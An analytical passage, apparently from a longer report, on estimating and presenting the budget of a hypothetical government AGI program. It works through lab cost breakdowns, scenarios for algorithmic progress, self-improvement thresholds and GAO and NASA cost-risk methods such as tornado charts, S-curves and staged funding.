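### The costs that better algorithms do not cut

A training run is a small part of an AI laboratory's spending. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion on research and development compute, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports and are somewhat speculative.

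Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into models it released, compared with 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Combining the two sources gives a rough division for a program that serves no customers:

| Company | Research compute | Staff and other costs | Final training runs, as a share of the total |
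|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 59% | 41% | 6%, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 51% | 49% | 12% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 60% | 40% | 7% |

Anthropic's more recent accounts are broadly similar. The revenue and operating loss in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) imply total costs of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Slightly over half of that was compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion, or 35% of all costs. That share is lower than the 42% in 2025, but total costs now include large payments to partners who resell Claude, which a public program would not make.

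If the run accounts for 10% of the illustrative program's total when g is 3, an $11 billion run in year five implies about $100 billion of other spending over the five years, or $20 billion a year. At Anthropic's proportions, about $54 billion of the $100 billion would go to experiments and $46 billion to staff, security and other costs. The security portion is probably too low, because a state program would have to guard against foreign intelligence services more thoroughly than a company does.

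The next table adds these lines to the cost of the run. It also shows what the program would cost if the cost of experiments were proportional to the cost of the run, and what it would cost if the run took place in the cheapest year.

| Yearly rate g | Run in year five, experiments fixed | Run in year five, experiments scale with the run | Run in the cheapest year, experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
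| 1.5x | $455 billion | $2.1 trillion | $204 billion (year 8.7) |
| 3x | $111 billion | $111 billion | $111 billion (year 4.8) |
| 6x | $100 billion | $48 billion | $77 billion (year 3.4) |
| 10x | $100 billion | $46 billion | $64 billion (year 2.8) |

With experiments fixed, progress of 10x a year instead of 3x saves about 10% of the program's budget, because faster progress can save no more than the cost of the run. Progress of 1.5x a year quadruples the budget. This result depends on the run's 10% share of the budget at 3x, but not very much. If the share were 6%, the program would cost 2.9 times as much at 1.5x as at 3x, and if it were 13%, about 5 times.

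The second column shows larger savings from fast progress, but the budget still can't fall below the cost of staff and security. The column probably overstates both the savings from fast progress and the added cost of slow progress, because only some experiments scale with the final run. The true figure for the slow case is likely between $455 billion and $2.1 trillion, and a program facing either sum would almost certainly wait.

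Waiting another year saves money as long as the cost of the run falls by more than the $20 billion needed to keep the program going that year. At 1.5x a year, this holds until late in the ninth year. If the program can choose the year of its run, the total cost varies only about threefold between the slowest and fastest rates. This calculation leaves out the value of having the system sooner, which usually matters a great deal to the governments that want one.

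A program has to order buildings and power before it knows how many chips a run will need. Better algorithms reduce that number, and so the space and electricity the run needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If a program ordered capacity on the assumption of 3x algorithmic progress a year and progress then jumped to 6x, it would own 2.8 times the capacity it needed 18 months later. It could use the surplus for experiments, but it would not get its money back. In the slow case, the program would need more buildings and power instead. A run of 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP is nearly as large as the one Berg and Ho imagined for the whole United States.

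A program that follows others may be able to lower its floor by skipping failed experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that, if so, final runs should take a larger share of a follower's compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, though that is a lower bound because some of the research spending went on those models too. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, so a program would be unwise to assume that following others will make its experiments cheap.

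### A rate that changes partway through

All these figures assume g stays constant for up to ten years. If algorithms improve 3x a year for five years and 1.5x a year for the next five, the total gain is about 1,850x, compared with 59,000x at a steady 3x. The effect on the program depends mostly on when the rate changes.

| Path of algorithmic progress | Gain over ten years | Cost of the run in year five | Years until $10 billion is enough |
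|---|---|---|---|
| 3x throughout | 59,000x | $11 billion | 5.1 |
| 3x for five years, then 1.5x | 1,850x | $11 billion | 5.2 |
| 3x for two years, then 1.5x | 230x | $89 billion | 8.3 |
| 3x for two years, then 6x | 15 million x | $1.4 billion | 4.0 |

A slowdown after year five comes too late to matter for this target, because the program has nearly reached it by then. A harder target, needing a million times the first-year compute, would be affordable on $10 billion after about 10 years at a steady 3x, but only after 15 or 16 years if progress slowed in year five.

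Changes in the first few years have larger effects, and slowdowns matter more than speedups. Halving the rate after year two delays the program by more than three years, while doubling it shortens the program by about one year. The slowdown adds $78 billion to the cost of a year-five run, and the speedup saves less than $10 billion.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort. It also describes how particular kinds of improvement run out. If the low-level code that runs on a chip is already 50% efficient, further work can at most double its speed. If a training process uses equal compute on two steps, eliminating the compute for one of them only halves the total. Better filtering of pretraining text may also be a one-time gain.

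Algorithmic progress has shown little sign of running out so far. Ho's essay compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this he estimates a rate of 2x to 5x a year, so progress of about 3x a year has plausibly lasted five years already. Nobody has a comparable record for ten years of post-training or reasoning.

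The supply of chips is the more immediate worry. In the model that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker built, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of research compute, with both measured in logarithms. For algorithmic progress to slow from 3x to 1.5x a year, compute growth would have to fall from, say, 4x a year to about 1.7x. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects chips to become 1.35x more efficient each year, and expects limits on wafer production to slow the growth in the number of chips from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027. Together, the later rates also give compute growth of about 1.7x a year. Both estimates are rough and their agreement is a coincidence, but it does mean that 1.5x isn't an extreme assumption for the later years.

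Dean projected 18 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, slightly below the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold. He also expected the leading company's compute to grow faster than the world's because the company would take a larger share each year, which can't continue indefinitely. According to a first-pass estimate by Epoch AI, the five best-supplied AI developers probably already had a little under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so increasing their share could perhaps double their compute only once more.

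Spending has not slowed yet in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's plans and concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

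Research may still get a smaller share of the chips. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing 3x to 4x a year and demand about 10x. Laboratories short of chips will be tempted to give more of them to paying customers. Local opposition is also holding up construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in The Economist that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI projects that spending growth will slow from about 2028, roughly the second year of a program starting now, so the third row of the table is a more relevant warning than the second.

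### Reasons to expect a speedup

The case for a faster rate is that AI systems have begun to do AI research. The evidence from 2026 is considerable, though most of it comes from the companies that sell the systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

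Outside evidence points the same way but is less dramatic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. In a METR survey, technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x.

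Despite this, the Epoch Capabilities Index is still rising about as fast as it did before AI coding agents became common. Better coding tools could be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, but we can't determine that from the index.

The important question for a ten-year budget is whether the feedback could become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and says it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

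- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which it sets at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by one log point (a factor of about 2.7), which is about 6.5

The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which gives the paper's 15% threshold. The paper gets its 9% estimate for recent progress by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

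The first quantity depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is 3x a year in this calculation. If the rate is 10x, the first quantity becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If the rate is 1.5x, the threshold rises to about 42%. So a planner who budgets with a high g assumes both that progress is fast and that it is more likely to speed up.

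The 9% is probably too high, however, as is the fourfold gain behind it. The METR survey's 1.4x to 2x would give 2% to 4% a point, which is under the threshold even at 10x a year. Research effort may also have started to grow faster than 3x a year, which would raise the threshold. In his essay, Ho makes the related argument that correcting the low estimates of progress makes a runaway feedback loop look more likely, but the finding that many improvements work only at large scale makes it look less likely. He isn't sure which effect is stronger.

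In METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They think an acceleration could fizzle out for lack of data, compute or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 survey, superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Those forecasts are now over a year old and predate most of the evidence above.

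An acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. According to the paper, AI could plausibly speed up this kind of work without comparable gains in other skills. A program to build a system that can do most intellectual work can't assume that a faster rate on programming tests applies to its own target.

Staff and experiments make up most of the illustrative program's budget, so even a broad acceleration would save little if it only made the training run cheaper. It would save much more if AI systems also took over research that the program pays people to do, provided the systems cost less than the people they replaced.

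## How to present the error bars

The people who approve a program need to see the uncertainty in the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in a form they can act on. The first step is to calculate how much a one-year interval widens over the life of the program.

### From one year to five

Yearly gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and the error is easiest to track in orders of magnitude. Suppose the forecast for one year could be off by e orders of magnitude in either direction. If the rate is constant but unknown, the same error repeats every year and totals t × e after t years. If the rate varies independently from year to year, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the total error is √t × e.

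MIRI's forecast of 20x a year has an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, or one order of magnitude either way. Over five years, the interval widens to plus or minus 5 orders of magnitude if the rate is the same every year, and to plus or minus 2.2 if each year's rate is independent.

| Years | Central fall in compute | Constant but unknown rate | Independent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20x | 2x to 200x | 2x to 200x |
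| 2 | 400x | 4x to 40,000x | 15x to 10,000x |
| 5 | 3.2 million x | 32x to 320 billion x | 19,000x to 550 million x |

Real uncertainty falls between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between one year's error and another's, the total error is:

e × √(t + t(t − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the five-year error is 3.9 orders of magnitude. A planner should probably assume a high correlation, because much of the uncertainty is about the past rate. MIRI's data gave 16x or 57x depending on how the author averaged them, and a planner who picks the wrong one makes the same mistake every year. Shocks can also last. Epoch AI thinks future progress depends on how fast investment grows and how far AI can replace human workers, and a change in either would affect several years in a row.

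The MIRI forecast can't support a five-year budget, though, whichever column one uses, because its author offered it for a single year. The interval is a personal judgement, and part of it probably reflects noise that does not compound. If someone misjudges one model's training compute by 3x, a forecast that starts from that model is off by 3x after one year and still by 3x after five, whereas the constant-rate column treats the five-year error as 3^5, or 243x.

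The central figure of 20x a year also gives a result over five years that there is no good reason to expect. It would cut the training compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the forecast's baseline model, from 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^18, only about ten times the compute of the largest runs in the MIT experiments.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues is a better basis for a five-year range because it covers eleven years of data. It estimates one average rate, so the constant-rate rule applies. The table uses the study's two published intervals and the illustrative program's final run, which would cost $10 trillion today. It also uses a chip improvement rate of 1.3x a year.

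| Halving time | Fall in compute after 5 years | Cost of the run in year five |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months (slow end, 90% interval) | 6.6x | $407 billion |
| 14 months (slow end, 95% interval) | 20x | $138 billion |
| 8 months (central) | 181x | $15 billion |
| 5 months (fast end, 95% interval) | 4,100x | $660 million |
| 2 months (fast end, 90% interval) | 1 billion x | $2,500 |

The fast-progress ends of the two intervals differ by a factor of about 260,000, and the slow-progress ends by a factor of three. Only the slow ends put the budget at risk, so the choice between the intervals matters much less to a finance ministry than it appears from the bottom row. Officials would rightly stop trusting an estimator who showed them a $2,500 training run for AGI.

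Plotting error bars as halving times is misleading. The central estimate of 8 months looks closer to the fast end, 2 months, than to the slow end, 22 months. Over five years, though, it gives 7.5 halvings, which is closer to the slow end's 2.7 than to the fast end's 30. An estimator should convert halving times to yearly factors before plotting them.

### Why the central rate understates the expected cost

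Suppose algorithmic progress is equally likely to be 1.5x or 6x a year. A budget based on the geometric mean, 3x, would be too low on average. In year five, the compute bill would be 1/7.6 of today's at 1.5x, 1/243 at 3x and 1/7,776 at 6x. The average of the 1.5x and 6x bills is about 1/15 of today's, which is 16 times the bill at 3x.

For the illustrative program's year-five run, the slow and fast cases average about $177 billion, against $11 billion at the central rate.

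The gap between the mean and median cost widens every year. The next table assumes a constant rate with a central value of 3x, an 80% interval of 1.5x to 6x, and a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a log scale). The interval is illustrative and loosely based on the range of frontier estimates. After t years, the standard deviation s of the natural log of cost is about 0.54 × t, and the mean exceeds the median by a factor of exp(s²/2).

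| Year of the run | 80% range around the median cost | Mean cost divided by median cost | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x either way | 1.2 | 61st |
| 2 | 4x either way | 1.8 | 71st |
| 3 | 8x either way | 3.7 | 79th |
| 5 | 32x either way | 39 | 91st |
| 10 | 1,000x either way | 2.2 million | 99.7th |

The standard American manual on estimating program costs is the US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020). According to its chapter on contingency, *Cost Contingency*, the mean of a program's cost distribution usually falls between the 55th and 65th percentiles. That holds for next year's training run but not for a run in year five, so advice that works for ships and aircraft may fail for the later run.

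GAO calls budgeting to the mean a common practice, though it doesn't consider any confidence level a best practice. *Budgeting to the Mean* (Garcia, 2017) argues that funding decisions should rest on the risk-adjusted mean, because a higher confidence level does not ensure that the estimate covers all the relevant risks. Budgeting to the mean is sensible when the mean is a little above the median. In the example, however, the year-five mean is about $430 billion, and most of that comes from the far slow end of the distribution, where algorithms get worse each year. Removing those impossible cases, which make up 2% of the distribution, lowers the mean to about $110 billion, so the mean is a poor basis for an appropriation here.

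Percentiles are more robust than the mean, since trimming the tail barely changes them. An estimator should still report the mean, with the tail cut at a defensible point, so that officials can see that the central case is optimistic on average.

### Official tools, and which ones still work

#### Sensitivity tables and tornado charts

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and records how the cost changes. GAO wants a documented reason for both ends of each range, and its *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* rejects varying every assumption by an arbitrary plus or minus percentage. Estimators should always include assumptions that they made for lack of knowledge and assumptions outside the program's control, and the rate of algorithmic progress fits both descriptions.

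The US Air Force planned to spend almost $240 million on moving an intelligence centre in England without doing a sensitivity analysis. Officials said the analysis was in effect already included, because their unit costs came from historical data and industry averages. GAO disagreed in *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating*, because averages from other projects do not show which assumption drives the cost of this one. A program that budgets for algorithmic progress of 3x a year because that is the historical average makes the same mistake.

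A tornado chart draws the results as horizontal bars with the widest at the top. These would be the bars for the year-five run, whose central cost is $11 billion:

| Assumption | Values tested | Cost of the run | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 6x or 1.5x a year | $350 million to $355 billion | published estimates |
| Compute the target needs | 100 or 10,000 times what $10 billion buys today | $1.1 billion to $111 billion | guess |
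| Hardware price-performance | 1.49x or 1.3x a year | $5.6 billion to $11 billion | two Epoch AI estimates |

The chart needs a log axis, because on a linear axis the parts of the bars that show savings would be too short to see. On a log axis, the first bar extends equally far in both directions. The second bar has no published basis, so by GAO's standard it hardly belongs in the chart, but leaving it out would hide one of the largest uncertainties in the program. It should stay, labeled as a guess.

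Varying one assumption at a time misses the effect of combinations. If algorithmic progress is 1.5x a year and the target also needs ten times more compute than expected, the run costs $3.5 trillion, far outside any single error bar.

A related method is to find the value at which the decision changes. GAO gives the example of the fuel price at which a vehicle program stops being attractive, and Britain's HM Treasury publishes worked examples of these "switching values" in its *Green Book supplementary guidance*. If the illustrative program will spend no more than $10 billion on its run, it needs algorithmic progress of at least 3.06x a year to finish in five years, or 1.53x a year to finish in ten.

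The rate of progress below which a promise fails is probably the most useful number to give a minister. It replaces a range of many orders of magnitude with a judgement a person can make, such as whether progress is likely to stay above 1.53x a year for a decade. It also shows how fragile a promise is. GAO calls an assumption very sensitive if a change of less than 10% would alter the choice, and sensitive if it takes a change of 10% to 50%. The five-year promise fails even if the rate stays at 3x, so the assumed rate is very sensitive for that promise. The ten-year promise holds until the rate has fallen by 49%, so there the assumed rate is sensitive.

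#### S-curves and confidence levels

An S-curve shows the probability that a program will cost no more than each possible sum. Estimators usually build it by simulation. They give each part of the budget a range of possible costs, draw one value at random from each range, add the values up, and repeat this thousands of times. In an example from GAO's *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, the point estimate of $825,000 has a 40% chance of being enough. A manager who wants 70% confidence would budget $1,096,000, about a third more.

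Most such examples involve modest ranges. For a drone program with a point estimate of $2.47 billion, GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* reports a median cost of $2.61 billion and an 80th-percentile cost of $2.79 billion, so going from 50% to 80% confidence adds 7% to the budget. When the rate of algorithmic progress is as uncertain as in the table above, the same step multiplies the cost of a year-five training run by almost ten.

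NASA adds the schedule. Its joint confidence level, as NASA (2012) defines it, is the probability that a project will meet both its cost target and its finish date. NASA's *NID 7120.148*, an interim directive for space projects, requires one before construction begins on projects expected to cost more than $250 million. Managers must normally plan and budget at 70% and fund at no less than 50%, and justify anything lower in writing. (That directive ran out in December 2025, and NASA lists the parent rules as effective until August 2026, so anyone copying them should look for a successor.)

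The joint level suits an AGI program because cost and date depend on the same unknown. At any level of confidence, the program can either hold the date and add money or hold the cost and add time:

| Confidence | Rate the program can tolerate | Run in year five, at any cost | Run at $10 billion, whenever that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3x a year | $11 billion | year 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.3x a year | $46 billion | year 6.4 |
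| 80% | 1.9x a year | $108 billion | year 7.6 |
| 90% | 1.5x a year | $355 billion | year 10.3 |

At the 70% confidence level NASA uses, a program that must do the run in year five has to set aside four times the run's central cost estimate, while one that can wait needs 16 more months. Waiting also adds staff and experiment costs, which are $20 billion a year in the example. With those included, both options cost roughly $140 billion at 70% confidence, and waiting is about $240 billion cheaper at 90%.

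Budgeting for higher confidence also reserves money that other programs could use. GAO cites research showing that if every program in a portfolio is budgeted at the 80th percentile of its own cost, the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the portfolio's cost. For the example program, going from 50% to 80% confidence would reserve about another $97 billion.

An S-curve can be misleading if it covers only part of the work. The US Navy modelled the uncertainty in the cost of designing and building three polar icebreakers, but not in their other costs, which made up about 75% of the total. GAO's *Chapter 12* found that nobody could then say how much confidence to place in the $9.8 billion baseline. An AGI program could easily model the training run in great detail, because the rate of algorithmic progress is interesting, while giving experiments and staff a single figure each.

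Of these tools, switching values and scenario tables work best for ranges that span many orders of magnitude. Tornado charts work if they use a log axis. Percentiles and joint confidence levels work if readers understand that the probabilities are judgements. GAO warns that experts' ranges have covered only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes, and there is no record of AGI programs to check such ranges against. A fixed-percentage contingency and a budget set at the untrimmed mean both fail completely.

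### A one-page presentation

In GAO's *Chapter 14*, the list of what to show management includes the purpose of the estimate, its ground rules, the cost drivers, the risk analysis and a comparison with an independent estimate. For the illustrative program, a single page could cover the essentials. It would open with the decision and the fixed facts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval requested | $40 billion over two years for staff and experiments, with no order yet for the final run |
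| Target | a fixed level of ability, defined by a frozen set of tests and a limit on the cost of each task |
| Compute needed with first-year methods | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, a guess that could be wrong by ten times either way |
| Cost floor | $20 billion a year, whatever the rate of algorithmic progress |
| Rate needed to finish within ten years | 1.53x a year, if the run may cost no more than $10 billion |

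The scenarios would come next, each with the type and source of its rate:

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 6x a year |
| What the rate covers | pretraining | pretraining | all training, among record-setting models |
| Source | experiments at MIT | text-prediction scores, 2012 to 2023 | benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 |
| Cheapest time for the run | year 8.7 | year 4.8 | year 3.4 |
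| Staff and experiments until then | $174 billion | $96 billion | $68 billion |
| Final run | $30 billion | $15 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $204 billion | $111 billion | $77 billion |
| Total if the run must take place in year five | $455 billion | $111 billion | $100 billion |

The third and fourth lines matter because the three rates measure different things. Without those lines, a reader could reasonably take the columns as low, middle and high estimates from one study. The estimator should also state the probability the program assigns to each column and who came up with it.

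One chart should show how the cost of the run falls over time in each scenario. It needs a log scale, with gridlines a factor of ten apart and a few familiar sums marked, such as the country's annual defence budget. Dates and total costs span less than a factor of six, so they are easier to read on a linear scale.

An independent estimate would make the page more credible, provided the second team chooses its own rate before it sees the program's. If both teams assume 3x, their agreement is little evidence that the budget is right.

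#### Review points

The page should end with the dates on which the program will measure the rate again and how it will respond to the result. Two years is long enough for the first review to be informative. By then, progress of 1.5x a year would have cut the compute needed for a given ability by 2.25x, and progress of 6x a year would have cut it by 36x, a 16x gap. After one year the gap would be only 4x, which errors in outside estimates of training compute could hide.

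Thresholds halfway between the scenarios on a log scale would be enough. If the two-year gain is below 4.5x, the program moves to the slow column, and if it is above 18x, it moves to the fast column.

The program has to measure the right kind of gain, since a catch-up rate would probably make it look ahead of schedule. It could test its progress more directly by training models at several sizes, with both its current methods and those of two years earlier, and comparing the results. Using several sizes would also show whether the gain grows with scale, as it did in the MIT experiments, and so whether small runs understate it.

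NASA's cost-overrun triggers would need loosening for training runs. Its largest projects must update their confidence level late in development if costs have run 5% over the baseline, and any project must set a new baseline at 30%. For a year-five training run, rounding the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 2.83x a year to 3x would be enough to trigger the 30% rule. Ordinary triggers still make sense for staff, buildings and experiments, where a 30% overrun is a real sign of trouble.

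### Can a treasury use a range this wide?

A finance ministry might object that an estimate of $77 billion to $455 billion doesn't help, because a parliament has to vote a single sum. Wide ranges can also weaken discipline, because the program's supporters will quote the low end, its opponents will quote the high end, and the estimator can claim to have been right whatever happens. GAO has found that decision-makers sometimes assume a new program will do much better than its predecessor just to fit it into an unrealistic budget, or to sell it. If the published range includes algorithmic progress of 6x a year, they can cite it to support that kind of assumption.

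A treasury rarely has to approve the whole program at once. In the example, the program costs $20 billion a year for the first two years in every scenario, because even in the fast case the training run does not begin until the middle of year four. The first vote is for $40 billion, and the rate of algorithmic progress hardly affects it. GAO, in *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, expects the range of possible costs to be widest at the start of any program and to narrow as the work becomes clearer. Here, the range would narrow mainly because people had measured the rate of algorithmic progress.

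Staging the commitment saves money on average. If 1.5x and 6x are equally likely, promising to finish in year five costs about $278 billion on average, while choosing the run's date after the review costs about $141 billion. If the government would rather stop than wait until year nine, the average falls to about $59 billion, but the chance of getting the system is then only 50%.

Finance ministries are also familiar with ranges. Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has published fan charts, alternative scenarios and sensitivity analysis since its first forecast in 2010, according to its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025). A fan chart draws a forecast as a band that widens with time, which suits a compounding rate. In *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026), the Government Actuary's Department says actuaries already use scenario analysis and stress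 testing widely. Britain's current spending manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), also leaves room for these methods. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, value for money is a balanced judgement that accounts for risk and uncertainty and doesn't rest on a single headline figure.

Staged funding works less well for a program that has promised to match the leading laboratories, because its costs rise while it waits for a review. Stages also create delays, and GAO notes that an agency can need many months to obtain extra funds and that such delays can add to costs.

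Construction is harder still, because the program would have to commit before anyone knows which scenario applies. In the fast case, it would have to order chips and power at about the time of the two-year review, and sites and grid connections perhaps earlier. It could reserve sites and connections first and order the chips after the review. A wrong guess would then waste only the money spent on sites and connections, which cost less than the chips.

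The option to stop is worth the $82 billion in the example only if the government would use it, and this political condition is the hardest to meet. By year two, a slow program would have spent $40 billion and hired thousands of people, and its managers would have a strong incentive to argue that progress was about to pick up. Agreeing on the thresholds before the first vote and having someone outside the program do the measurement would at least make a bad result harder to explain away.
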